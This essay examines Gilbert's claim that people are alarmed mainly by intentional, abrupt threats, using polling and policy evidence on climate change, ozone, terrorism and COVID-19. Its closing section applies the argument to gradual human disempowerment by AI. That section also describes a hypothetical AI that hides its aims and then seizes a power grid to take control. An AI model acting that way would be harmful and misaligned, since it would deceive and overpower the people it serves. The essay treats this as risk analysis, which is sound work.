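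A direct question about worry is therefore a better measure. The 9/11 Commission wrote that, as far as it could determine, no polling organisation had asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001, but it seems to have missed a Gallup poll. In April 2000 Gallup asked 1,006 adults how worried they were that they or a relative would be the victim of an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which an American had killed 168 people. Four percent were very worried and 20 percent somewhat worried. On the night of 11 September 2001, Gallup asked about terrorism in general, and 23 percent were very worried and 35 percent somewhat worried.

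Carroll (2005) reports in *American Public Opinion About Terrorism* that worry had earlier fallen from 42 percent a few days after the Oklahoma City bombing to 35 percent a year later and 24 percent in 2000. Al-Qaeda was becoming more dangerous during those years. The 2000 question was about an attack like Oklahoma City, though, so it is an imperfect measure of how people felt about foreign terrorists.

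Some of the calm probably came from ignorance, because people can't fear an enemy they have barely heard of. But officials knew much more than the public, and the 9/11 Commission judged that the government's efforts against al-Qaeda were far smaller than its efforts to contain Serbia in the 1990s. The Commission also concluded that by September 2001 the news media and the public had been clearly warned that terrorists meant to kill Americans in large numbers.

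Al-Qaeda's intentions were plain well before September 2001, but most of the alarm came after thousands of people had died. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks, which could justify the earlier calm but doesn't help Gilbert, who says that people focus on what others intend. His imagined dictator who inflicts climate change on Americans might have met with a slow response too, at least until the damage became impossible to ignore.

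### Dread and unfamiliarity

Research on risk offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on an enemy. Starting in the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate how risky many hazards were, from bicycles to nuclear power. People also judged whether those exposed had chosen the risk and could control it, and whether the harm was immediate or delayed. Slovic reviewed the results in *Perception of risk* (1987).

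Many of these ratings go together. People who think a hazard is uncontrollable, for example, usually also think that it could be catastrophic. Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that can account for most of the pattern in many ratings. Two scales did most of the work:

- Dread is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal, and whose risks and benefits fall on different people.
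- Unfamiliarity, which Slovic calls unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, invisible and poorly understood, and whose effects are delayed.

Lay people's judgments of risk followed dread closely. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments followed annual deaths much more closely, which is closer to Gilbert's standard of expected harm.

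Nuclear power was rated at or near the undesirable end of every quality. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it twentieth. Nuclear power can cause this alarm without anyone intending harm. People can't see or smell radiation, so they can't tell whether they have been exposed. An accident could ruin a whole region, and cancer might follow decades later. Nuclear power's association with atomic bombs, which do involve an enemy, may add to the alarm.

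Radiation alone doesn't produce this response, because the same people rated X-rays as much less dreaded and more familiar than nuclear power. Doctors give X-rays in small doses for the patient's benefit. Neither X-rays nor nuclear power stations involve an enemy, so intention can't explain the difference.

Slovic's results also fit badly with Gilbert's third feature, since they suggest that distant harm does not always leave people calm. People saw the harm from nuclear power as delayed, and delay is part of what makes a hazard unfamiliar. For many people, the long wait for a cancer seems to make radiation more frightening, perhaps because they can never be sure that they are safe.

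Dread explains several of the historical cases fairly well. Skin cancer can be fatal, and nobody could avoid a thinner ozone layer by not using spray cans. COVID-19 was new, potentially fatal and hard to control. Al-Qaeda had killed too few Americans to seem catastrophic until September 2001. The difference between American and European reactions to ozone loss is harder to explain, since the cancer was the same on both continents.

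The dread explanation also has general weaknesses. Dread is close to alarm itself, so saying that people are alarmed by what they dread explains little unless one can say what causes the dread. The same people usually rated both the dread and the risk, and someone who already thinks a hazard is risky may call it dreadful for that reason. Slovic's raters mostly judged technologies and everyday activities, and they didn't rate intention, so his results can't rule it out as a cause. An enemy may well help make a hazard feel uncontrollable, since enemies adapt.

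Climate change is a problem for Slovic as well as for Gilbert. It is potentially catastrophic, involuntary for most of its victims and beyond any individual's control, and from these features alone one would expect it to cause a lot of dread.

### Loewenstein on the lack of fear

George Loewenstein and Daniel Schwartz, in an essay on climate change, call this missing response a "fear deficit". Like Gilbert, they start from evolution. They describe emotions as programmes that prepare the mind and body for situations our ancestors often faced, and say fear evolved when most hazards were close at hand. But they list predators and sudden changes in the natural environment alongside human enemies, so on their account people can fear a bear or a flood without an enemy being involved.

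They give three reasons why the fear system responds weakly to climate change:

- Fear fades when a danger stays the same or changes too slowly to notice, even if it remains just as serious.
- Fear responds much more to immediate outcomes than to delayed ones.
- Fear needs consequences that people can perceive. One more cigarette or one more hour of air conditioning makes no visible difference, so people ignore it.

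The first two reasons closely resemble Gilbert's claims about abruptness and imminence. The essay leaves out intention and moral offence, so if it is right, half of Gilbert's list and the point about small contributions are enough to explain calm about warming. Loewenstein and Schwartz also apply the idea to a danger that has no enemy and is not environmental. They argue that stock and housing bubbles grow because investors feel too little fear, although news reports usually blame the crash on too much fear.

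This account fits the alarm over COVID-19, which was close and fast, and the calm about al-Qaeda, whose attacks were far away. It doesn't fit the American response to ozone loss, because the harm was distant and no single can of hairspray made a visible difference. The essay reports no new data. Like Gilbert's, it is an informed argument about why people aren't afraid, and its claim about each reason needs to be tested separately.

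Worry about terrorism gives mixed evidence on whether fear fades. After the September 11 attacks, the share of Americans who were worried fell from 58 percent to about 40 percent by the end of 2001, as Loewenstein and Schwartz would expect. But according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, it then stayed at about 40 percent for well over a decade, although no attack on that scale followed. Over the same period, terrorism almost disappeared from Gallup's list of the country's most important problems. An enemy may keep people worried for longer than other dangers do, but confirming this would require a similarly long record of worry about a frightening accident.

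### What the cases leave of the claim about intention

The next table compares the clearest cases on all four features, as they probably seemed to the people named.

| Danger | Intended | Morally offensive | Imminent | Abrupt | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss, Americans in the 1970s | No | Hardly | No | No | Yes |
| Ozone loss, most Europeans in the 1970s | No | Hardly | No | No | Little |
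| COVID-19, Americans in March 2020 | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear accident at Fukushima, Germans in 2011 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Al-Qaeda, Americans before September 2001 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Little |
| Al-Qaeda, Americans just after the attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

COVID-19 shows that alarm does not require an enemy. An enemy also does not always cause alarm, as the case of al-Qaeda before September 2001 shows. Ozone loss had none of the four features, yet Americans responded to it in the 1970s, which counts against Gilbert's stronger claim that threats lacking them fail to alarm people. This case is weaker evidence than the other two because giving up spray cans was so easy.

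These cases don't refute the weaker claim that an enemy adds to alarm. They can't show how much an enemy adds, because they were hand-picked, and several were included because they break Gilbert's pattern. In this table, imminence matches alarm more often than intention does, but a selection of Pearl Harbor, the anthrax letters and a few neglected diseases would make intention look like the main cause of alarm.

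Hindsight can also bias the entries. Anyone who knows that Germans reacted strongly to Fukushima can easily decide that the danger must have seemed imminent to them. If every danger that alarms people counts as imminent because it alarms them, no case can contradict Gilbert.

### A comparison that would test the weaker claim

A fairer test would begin with a long list of dangers, chosen by a rule that ignores how people reacted. Researchers might take every cause of death above some annual toll in one country, along with the main risks in its government's official register. One group of raters would then score each danger on the four features and on dread and unfamiliarity, without seeing any data on alarm. Other researchers would collect the share of people who worry about each danger and the amount the government spends on it. They could then estimate an equation such as this one:

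alarm = a + b × intention + c × expected harm + d × imminence + e × abruptness + error

The number *b* is how much alarm an enemy adds when the other factors stay the same. Researchers would have to estimate it both with and without dread in the equation. If an enemy alarms people partly by making a danger feel uncontrollable, including dread would leave some of the effect of intention out of *b*, while omitting it would mean that *b* also included the effect of dread that has other causes.

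Even with a long list, intended dangers would differ from others in ways nobody had measured. Researchers could get around this by studying events whose cause was unclear at first. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York on 12 November 2001, killing 265 people, and many people suspected terrorists. Investigators later found that the co-pilot's use of the rudder had broken off the plane's tail fin. The likely cause changed, but the crash was the same. Gallup's nearest polls found 39 percent worried about terrorism on 2–4 November and 35 percent on 26–27 November, but they are too far apart to separate the effect of the crash from that of other events that month.

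Researchers could use daily polls after a plane crash to measure how much people's worry about flying falls when investigators rule out a bomb. The fall would support Gilbert's explanation only if it were much larger than the change in the real risk and rivaled the effect of, say, a tenfold difference in deaths. Laboratory studies of harm magnification, in which intention less than doubled people's estimates of harm, suggest that the fall would be smaller than that.

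## Whether climate inaction comes from a lack of alarm

Premise 3 is that people and governments do little about climate change because it lacks the four features. This is true only if people are calm about climate change and their calm is what holds governments back. Popular accounts tend to treat these two claims as one. TIME's *The Battle Over Global Warming Is All in Your Head* reported that 69 percent of Americans accepted that the earth was warming, asked why the country wasn't doing anything about it, and offered Gilbert's four reasons as one answer.

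### How worried people say they are

The Global Climate Change Survey is the widest survey on the subject. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk collected nearly 130,000 interviews for it in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022, and published the results in 2024. Of those interviewed, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income every month to fight global warming, 86 percent thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more.

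At most, these answers show that people say they are alarmed. Nobody had to pay, and Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) warns that saying you will give up income is different from doing it. People might also have agreed to give 1 percent for cancer research. Willingness was lowest in rich countries, at 48 percent in both the United States and Britain, so Gilbert's description fits his readers better than it fits most of the world.

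Andre and his colleagues also asked people to guess what share of others in their country would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, 26 points too low. They told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, that in 110 of the 125 countries most people thought fewer than half of their fellow citizens would contribute. They consider this underestimate harmful because people contribute more to a common cause when they expect others to contribute too.

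Gilbert accepts that people copy what they think others do. He told Santos about an experiment with signs asking hotel guests to reuse their towels, in which the most effective sign said that most guests did. If people do behave this way, someone who is alarmed by warming may still do nothing because she thinks nobody else cares.

But the gap could be smaller than it looks. People who want to seem generous may exaggerate their own willingness to pay and judge other people's more honestly, in which case the guess of 43 percent may be closer to the share who would really pay. Correcting the mistake doesn't seem to achieve much either. Vlasceanu and colleagues told some people how many of their compatriots saw climate change as an emergency, but neither this message nor the others they tested led people to plant more trees.

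### Climate change beside terrorism

Gilbert's claim is comparative, so the main question is whether fewer people worry about warming than about terrorism. For *International Opinion on Global Threats*, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether each of five dangers was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. The median share who chose "major threat" was 69 percent for terrorism and 67 percent for climate change.

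The country figures in Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) vary much more. More people saw climate change than terrorism as a major threat in 14 countries, more saw terrorism that way in ten, and the two tied in Brazil. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much, but others are large. In Australia, 63 percent called climate change a major threat and 36 percent terrorism, while in Nigeria 54 percent said so of climate change and 89 percent of terrorism. In the United States, the shares were 51 percent for climate change and 61 percent for terrorism.

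More recent American polls show no such gap. In April 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how big a problem various things were in the country. Gallup's closest questions, asked in two separate polls, are about the person answering. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* covers people who expect warming to threaten them or their way of life during their lifetime. *Work and Education* (2026) covers people who are very or somewhat worried that they or a relative will become a victim of terrorism.

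| Poll | What the figure counts | Climate change | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries, spring 2025 | "Major threat" to the country (median) | 67% | 69% |
| Pew Research Center, United States, spring 2025 | "Major threat" to the country | 51% | 61% |
| Pew Research Center, United States, April 2026 | "Very big problem" in the country | 39% | 38% international, 36% domestic |
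| Gallup, March 2026, and Gallup, August 2026 | Personal threat or worry | 45% | 37% |

All of these figures measure stated alarm. The first three rows record judgments about the country, which people can make without any emotion. Gallup's terrorism question, which is about worry, comes closest to measuring felt alarm. The last row is a loose comparison, because "during your lifetime" covers decades and people can expect a threat to their way of life without expecting to become victims.

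Climate change ranked much higher in an earlier Pew survey. In 2019 TIME reported that 13 of 26 countries rated it their top threat, against eight for the Islamic State. In 2025 no country surveyed ranked it first. Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *Global climate change as a threat*, found that since 2022 the share of people who call it a major threat had fallen by 11 points in Greece, Italy and the Netherlands, though the danger had not decreased. Part of the drop in rank comes from a change in the list of threats, which by 2025 included false information online, now the most widespread worry on the list.

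Pew's April 2026 list raises another difficulty for Gilbert's argument. The problems Americans most often called very big were money in politics (74 percent), the cost of health care (73 percent) and inflation (66 percent). People may blame politicians or insurers for these, but hardly anyone thinks insurers raise prices to hurt patients. The most common worries on the list are mostly about harm that people cause as a by-product of pursuing something else.

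The national average hides a wide partisan divide over climate change. Gracia and Shepard (2026) report in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* that 39 percent of adults called it a very big problem, including 63 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans. Fifteen percent of all adults said it was no problem at all, compared with 4 percent for international terrorism.

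Some of this stated worry reflects people's opinion of the president, since it changed far more than the dangers themselves did when the presidency changed hands. In Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026), the average share of Republicans who worried a great deal about national issues fell from 53 percent in President Biden's last year to 30 percent in March 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 37 to 51 percent.

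Americans voice worry about global warming far more than they act on it. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 930 registered voters in April 2026. Forty-nine percent thought global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress, but only 10 percent had contacted an official about it in the past year, and 2 percent were taking part in a campaign. Fifty-nine percent said a congressional candidate's position on fossil fuels wouldn't decide their vote.

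This is the best evidence in the polls for premise 3, since we would expect it if people knew about a danger without feeling much. But it lacks a comparison with terrorism. Few Americans probably wrote to Congress in 2002 to ask for airport screeners either, yet the government hired tens of thousands. A shortage of letters and marches can explain why the government neglects climate change only if letters and marches made it spend on terrorism.

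### What governments spend

Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, compared the two reactions as Gilbert had a year earlier, but with better figures. He noted that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than economists expected the country to pay under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

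The comparison is striking but slightly unfair, because it sets the war's actual cost against the treaty's expected cost. Before the invasion, White House officials predicted the war would cost $50 to 60 billion, so Americans who supported it in 2003 didn't knowingly choose to spend more on Iraq than on the climate.

Sunstein argues that people make a rough, intuitive comparison of costs and benefits. After September 2001, they thought strong measures against terrorism would bring large benefits soon, whereas measures against warming looked expensive and slow to bring benefits. He thinks several habits of mind distort the comparison. One is the availability heuristic, which is judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) describes another, in which people feeling a strong emotion attend to how bad an outcome would be and neglect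 how likely it is. He also lists outrage and shortsightedness, which correspond roughly to Gilbert's moral offence and imminence, but Gilbert's essay has no counterpart to cost.

In an interview with The Real News, Sunstein said that President Bush had helped people imagine the worst case by asking what would happen if Saddam Hussein attacked. Some of the alarm that supported the war came from the government that wanted to fight it. When leaders create alarm, an explanation of their actions can't start from a lack of it.

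Gilbert's claim that the government spent "essentially nothing" on warming was an exaggeration even in 2006. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported about $5 billion of climate spending for 2004, mostly on science and energy technology. Homeland security cost more than $50 billion in 2006, not counting the wars. By 2017 the office's climate figure had reached about $13 billion, though most of it went to programmes with some other main purpose, such as nuclear energy research. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put counterterrorism spending that year at $175 billion, including the wars. In both comparisons the government spent at least ten times as much on terrorism, so Gilbert was right about the imbalance.

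The claim became plainly false for a while in 2022, when Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act. Officials estimated at the time that the act would put nearly $400 billion into clean energy and climate programmes over ten years. That is about $40 billion a year, close to a quarter of what the country spent on counterterrorism in 2017. In July 2025 a new Congress ended or shortened many of the tax credits. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that older climate policies were also quickly reversed.

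Budgets are also a poor measure of effort. A rule that makes carmakers sell more efficient cars costs the Treasury very little, and a carbon tax raises money. The American ban on CFC sprays would count for almost nothing by Gilbert's measure, although it cut off a large source of CFC emissions. A fair comparison would add up what laws against each danger cost everyone, including companies and their customers.

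### Steady worry and changing policy

The United States since 2017 offers a simple test of premise 3, because worry about the climate has been nearly constant while policy has changed several times. According to Gallup, 45 percent of Americans worried a great deal about global warming in 2017, 46 percent in 2020 and 44 percent in 2026, with a low of 39 percent in 2023. Over the same years the government announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and later rejoined it. It then passed the largest climate law in its history, repealed much of that law and left the treaty again.

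Public alarm about the climate barely changed, so it can't explain policy changes this large. Elections explain them, since each reversal followed a change of president, and most voters had other matters on their minds.

Gilbert could answer that the level of worry matters more than its changes. If nearly everyone were alarmed, no president would dare to repeal a climate law, just as neither party abolished airport screening after taking office. This is a good reply. Only 6 percent of Republicans worried a great deal in 2026, which helps to explain why repeal did their leaders so little political harm. But a theory about human brains can't explain why Republicans in particular are so calm.

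### Four other explanations

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several other reasons why governments do so little about climate change. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen under each if many more people became alarmed.

| Explanation | Why governments do little | What would follow from more alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's | Climate change doesn't set off the brain's alarm | Governments would act |
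| Collective action and cost | Each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with the world | Little, unless other countries acted too or cuts became cheap |
| Organised obstruction | Fossil fuel companies block laws and spread doubt | A harder fight, with laws passing where the companies are weak |
| Partisan identity | People take the position of their own side | More worry on one side and more resistance on the other |
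| Socially organised silence | People who worry avoid the subject | Little, until people began to talk about it |

**Collective action and cost.** Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's damage gains $20 from its own cut and loses $30 overall. If ten such countries each cut a tonne, each pays $50 and avoids $200 of damage. They would all benefit from cutting together, but each does better by leaving the cuts to the others.

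More alarm would not necessarily lead a country to cut emissions alone. If people in one of these countries believed the damage was twice as large, a tonne cut at home would be worth $40 to them, which is still less than it costs. Acting alone would make sense only if they thought the damage was at least two and a half times as large. By contrast, most of the benefit of guarding an airport stays in the country that pays for it. The gap between spending on terrorism and on warming could therefore arise among people who judged both dangers accurately and cared only about their own country.

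The same reasoning fits the ozone treaty, which promised the United States benefits far greater than its costs. It also fits an OECD experiment that surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. According to Our World in Data, support for climate policies depended on whether people thought the policies would work, whether they expected to lose money and whether they thought the poor would pay the most. A video explaining the policies raised support more than one about climate change's effects, and showing both raised it most. People who already know about a danger may therefore need another warning less than a remedy they trust.

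But countries do more than they would if they were purely selfish. In 2005–06, when Gilbert was writing, 82 percent of Britons said they were concerned about global warming. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which committed the country to deep emissions cuts although Britain produced only about 2 percent of the world's emissions. Public concern probably helped to pass the law, as Gilbert would expect, but the law stayed in force even after concern had fallen to 60 percent by the early 2010s.

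One explanation for climate inaction is organised obstruction, in which companies paid to keep the public calmer than it should be. In 2017, the historians of science Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes published a comparison of what ExxonMobil's scientists wrote about climate change with what the company told newspaper readers in paid articles. About 80 percent of the scientific papers and internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the planet, but only 12 percent of the paid articles did, while most expressed doubt.

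NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 58 percent of Americans know that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 20 percent still think there is a lot of disagreement among them. The companies can't be responsible for all of this doubt, since many people know little about what scientists think on any subject. Obstruction can also succeed without public doubt, because a company can lobby a few senators whatever voters believe.

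If industry obstruction alone explained climate inaction, countries with rich oil industries should do the least. The United States fits, but Norway, which earns far more from oil and gas for its size, has taxed carbon since 1991 and has persuaded nearly all new car buyers to go electric. It also still exports oil. An industry may be able to protect its most important sales without stopping every climate policy.

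In a 2012 paper in Nature Climate Change, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether people are calm about climate change because they don't understand the science. They measured how well 1,540 American adults understood science and numbers, and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. Those who understood the most were slightly less worried on average, and they were also the most divided. Greater understanding went with more worry among people with egalitarian values, and with less worry among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

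Kahan argues that a person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate but a large effect on how her friends see her. It therefore makes sense for her to agree with them, and a clever person is better at finding reasons to do so. Like Gilbert's explanation, this one is psychological, but it doesn't depend on whether a threat is intentional or abrupt.

Changes over time fit this account well. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told Gallup that warming was caused mainly by human pollution. By 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent, though both groups had lived through the same 25 years of weather. Political leaders have encouraged the split. Heatmap's *Trump Blasts 'Stupid People' Climate Consensus in UN Speech* quotes the president calling climate change "the greatest con job ever perpetuated on the world". The divide also exists outside the United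 States. Poushter and colleagues found that in 15 countries, people on the left were much more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat. In Germany, a quarter of people who liked the nationalist party Alternative for Germany saw it that way, against 78 percent of those who disliked it.

Kahan's study was correlational, and his account doesn't explain why the parties took the sides they did. Explaining that requires a history of donors, regions and leaders, and obstruction is part of that history.

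**Socially organised silence.** The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 in a small town in western Norway she called Bygdaby. Snow came very late, the ski slopes opened with artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. In *Living in Denial* (2011) she reports that residents knew about global warming and that the newspapers connected it with the weather. Yet residents rarely discussed it for long, and the town made no political response.

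Norgaard's interviews suggested that climate change made people afraid, helpless and guilty, partly because Norway had grown rich on oil. In her account, they were alarmed but helped each other avoid these feelings by following local customs about what to talk about and when. If she is right, stronger warnings could make matters worse by giving people more to avoid. However, a message that Vlasceanu and colleagues designed to provoke negative emotions about the climate made people more willing to share information about it online.

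Silence would also produce the mistake that Andre and his colleagues found, because people who never hear their neighbours mention the climate will assume that the neighbours don't care. But Norgaard studied only one town, and an observer can't easily tell people who avoid a painful subject from people who find it dull. Her evidence that people were avoiding the subject depends on how they described their feelings to an interviewer who had come to ask about them.

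These explanations are compatible. High costs give companies a reason to fight climate policy, their political allies make that opposition a party position, and people in politically mixed company learn to avoid a subject that starts arguments. The features Gilbert describes could play a part at any of these steps. Of the accounts in the table, partisan identity best fits the American reversals, and collective action best fits the fact that nearly every country falls short.

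### Rich and Klein on human nature

In August 2018, two writers argued publicly over Gilbert's kind of explanation. The novelist and journalist Nathaniel Rich had written *Losing Earth*, which filled an issue of The New York Times Magazine. It covered the years from 1979 to 1989, when American scientists and officials understood the problem and came close to agreeing on a treaty. Rich thought that the oil industry and the Republican Party were not yet the obstacles they later became, and he blamed the failure largely on people's inability to give up present comfort for the distant future.

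Naomi Klein, a Canadian writer who blames climate change on unregulated capitalism, replied within days in The Intercept, an online magazine. She rejected the appeal to human nature and argued that the timing was terrible. In the late 1980s, scientists reached agreement just as governments were deregulating industry, cutting taxes and signing trade deals that, in her view, made strong climate laws almost impossible. She also objected that "we" didn't fail, because many societies have planned for distant generations and most people in the world had no say in what Washington did.

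Rich's own story supports her on one point. At a conference in the Dutch town of Noordwijk in November 1989, more than 60 countries were ready to discuss a binding limit on emissions. The American delegation, following the wishes of White House chief of staff John Sununu, helped block the limit. A few officials made that decision, and the evolution of the human brain doesn't easily explain why the American ones refused and the Dutch ones didn't.

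But the Montreal Protocol is a problem for both writers. Governments signed it in 1987, near the end of Rich's decade and at the height of Klein's age of deregulation, with Reagan in the White House. Neither human nature nor capitalism prevented them from agreeing to give up a profitable product for the sake of people not yet born. CFCs were a small business, and their largest maker could sell the substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The cost of giving up each product explains the difference between the two treaties better than human nature or the politics of the 1980s, which were the same for both.

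### Alike brains and different policies

The strongest objection to premise 3 comes from a reader's 2006 letter replying to Gilbert's essay, which pointed out that human brains are alike everywhere but countries' climate policies differ. If evolution left everyone unable to take warming seriously, Swedes should be as unable as Americans. Yet Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, at a rate that now exceeds $100 a tonne, while the United States has never had a national carbon tax. Australia brought in a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, and evolution can't explain a change that fast.

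Laws aimed at the climate, such as Sweden's carbon tax, are better evidence of climate action than a country's emissions are. An average American causes roughly three times as much carbon dioxide as an average French person, but France built its nuclear power stations mainly because it feared for its oil supply in the 1970s.

Stated alarm doesn't match climate policy well across countries, so it is hard to defend Gilbert's argument by saying that people in some countries are more alarmed, perhaps because their leaders or newspapers make the threat seem closer. In Pew Research Center's 2025 figures, 78 percent of the Japanese and 77 percent of South Koreans called climate change a major threat, against 64 percent of Swedes. Yet Japan and South Korea still get a large part of their electricity from coal, and Sweden gets almost none. Sweden also has rivers it can dam, which makes it easier to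 avoid coal regardless of how alarmed people are.

The best reply on Gilbert's behalf is that climate policy is difficult everywhere because people everywhere have the same psychology and the danger doesn't alarm them, but some countries have found better political ways around the difficulty. Gilbert's example of retirement saving fits this reply, since withholding money from people's pay gets them to save without making them any better at it. The reply also fits the fact that even the most ambitious countries have done less than the goals of the Paris Agreement require.

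The reply is reasonable, but it does not explain why the United States does less than Sweden, although Gilbert's own evidence was the American budget. It also does not establish how much of the shortfall common to all countries comes from their shared psychology, because every country is also tempted to let others pay, and that could produce the same shortfall.

Other dangers can help separate the two explanations. If the lack of an enemy explains inaction, countries should neglect other dangers without one, even when they would get the full benefit of acting. Ordinary air pollution is such a danger, and it usually does its damage slowly. Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after a thick smog killed thousands of people in London, and the United States passed a strong law in 1970. Both countries cleaned up their air considerably, though air pollution still kills millions of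 people a year elsewhere. The London smog was sudden, so Britain's response supports Gilbert's fourth feature, suddenness, but not his first, an intentional enemy.

If free-riding explains inaction, we would expect countries to neglect even an intentional enemy when an ally will deal with it. For decades after the Cold War, most European members of NATO spent less on defence than the alliance's guideline of 2 percent of national income and relied on the United States to make up the difference. Many kept doing so after Russia, an identifiable enemy with a plan and an army, seized Crimea in 2014. Most raised their spending past the guideline only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and under heavy American pressure.

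## Whether the argument carries over to gradual disempowerment by AI

Tyler Emerson forwarded Gilbert's essay to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, within three days of its publication. James Hughes of Trinity College in Connecticut had sent it to a mailing list on existential risks earlier the same day. Neither man added a comment, so it is unclear whether they thought it applied to AI.

Gilbert did not apply the four features to AI in the essay, and the inference that they apply has the same weaknesses that appeared in the cases of ozone loss and al-Qaeda. The AI danger most like climate change is the slow loss of human influence to AI, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. It can happen even if AI systems don't seek power or work together.

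### How people could lose influence without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People have some open control, through voting and choosing what to buy. They also have hidden influence, because companies, armies and governments can't function without them. A king who needs soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them alive, even if he cares nothing for them and never holds an election.

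AI could weaken both kinds of influence in stages:

1. Companies give work to AI because it is cheaper or better than their staff. A company that refuses loses customers to its rivals.
2. People earn less from work, and they can no longer get their way by refusing to do it. A strike by bus drivers achieves nothing if software drives the buses.
3. Governments come to rely on AI for revenue, administration and defence, so they have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content.
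4. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and argument that people take in. In the past, a culture that left its people unable to feed themselves died out with them. An economy that runs without human labour removes that limit.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Whoever has money can influence laws and opinions, and changed opinions affect what people buy and how they vote.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently. They also expect AI to make existing problems worse. Social media companies already profit when people scroll for longer than they would like, and better AI could help them keep people scrolling even longer.

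The gradual disempowerment argument assumes that institutions serve people fairly well today. Someone who thinks governments already listen mainly to the rich would say the decline began long before AI. A loss without an agreed starting point is hard to notice, and so less likely to alarm people.

### A slow loss of influence beside a hostile AI

The table compares gradual disempowerment with a hypothetical case in which an AI system hides its aims and then one day shuts down a country's power grid to take control. It gives a rough judgment of how each danger would look to an ordinary person.

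| Gilbert's feature | Hostile AI attack | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Yes | Mostly no, though companies choose each step |
| Morally offensive | Yes | Partly, for example when people lose their jobs |
| Imminent | Only if people believe that an attack is close | Partly, if the loss has already begun |
| Abrupt | Yes | No |

A hostile AI would be the intentional enemy that climate change lacks, at least for people who accept that a machine can want something. The harm from gradual disempowerment is mostly a by-product, but some of its steps come closer to intended harm than warming does. A bus company gains nothing from the warming its exhaust causes, but when it replaces its drivers with AI, it saves money because it no longer pays them. The drivers' loss is the means to the company's profit, and harm as a means counts as intended on the stricter definition. The wider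 loss of human influence is still a by-product, since no company sets out to cause it.

Losing work to machines can offend people. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines they blamed for ruining their trade. The Luddites could name the employers who had hurt them. But much of the influence people stand to lose to AI is influence they would give away for convenience. Someone who lets an AI assistant pick her news and write to her member of parliament harms nobody she can see, and she would probably find it strange if anyone were angry with her.

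It is less clear whether a hostile AI or gradual disempowerment seems more imminent. Many people regard a hostile AI as science fiction, whereas AI already does some paid work. But the near part of gradual disempowerment is small, and the catastrophic part is further off.

The two dangers differ most clearly in how abrupt they are, but "gradual" here may only mean slower than a takeover. If AI advances quickly, disempowerment might take years instead of generations. Suppose that people's share of paid work fell from 100 to 20 percent in ten years. Someone whose baseline shifts to the average of the last five years would feel a gap of 24 points, which would be hard to miss. If the same fall took eighty years, the gap would be only 3 points.

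Gilbert's list suggests that people would respond much more strongly to an attack by a rogue AI than to gradual disempowerment, though the case of al-Qaeda suggests they might not do so in advance. Paul Slovic's work on dread suggests the same difference, even without an intentional enemy. A rogue AI seems uncontrollable, unfamiliar and deadly, while gradual disempowerment would come through useful products that people choose. So even if surveys found that people feared a hostile AI much more, they would not establish that its hostility was the reason.

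### Whether people could respond in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slowness makes the danger easier to deal with. People may recognise an AI takeover, or a coup by people using AI, too late to stop it. But they could watch gradual disempowerment as it developed, understand it better than anyone can today, and use powerful AI to help fix it. If it threatened everybody, everybody would have a strong reason to act. The critique concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

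Gilbert argues that people respond poorly to slow changes, which would include gradual disempowerment by AI. The response to climate change supports him to some extent, but governments did deal with ozone loss, which also built up slowly.

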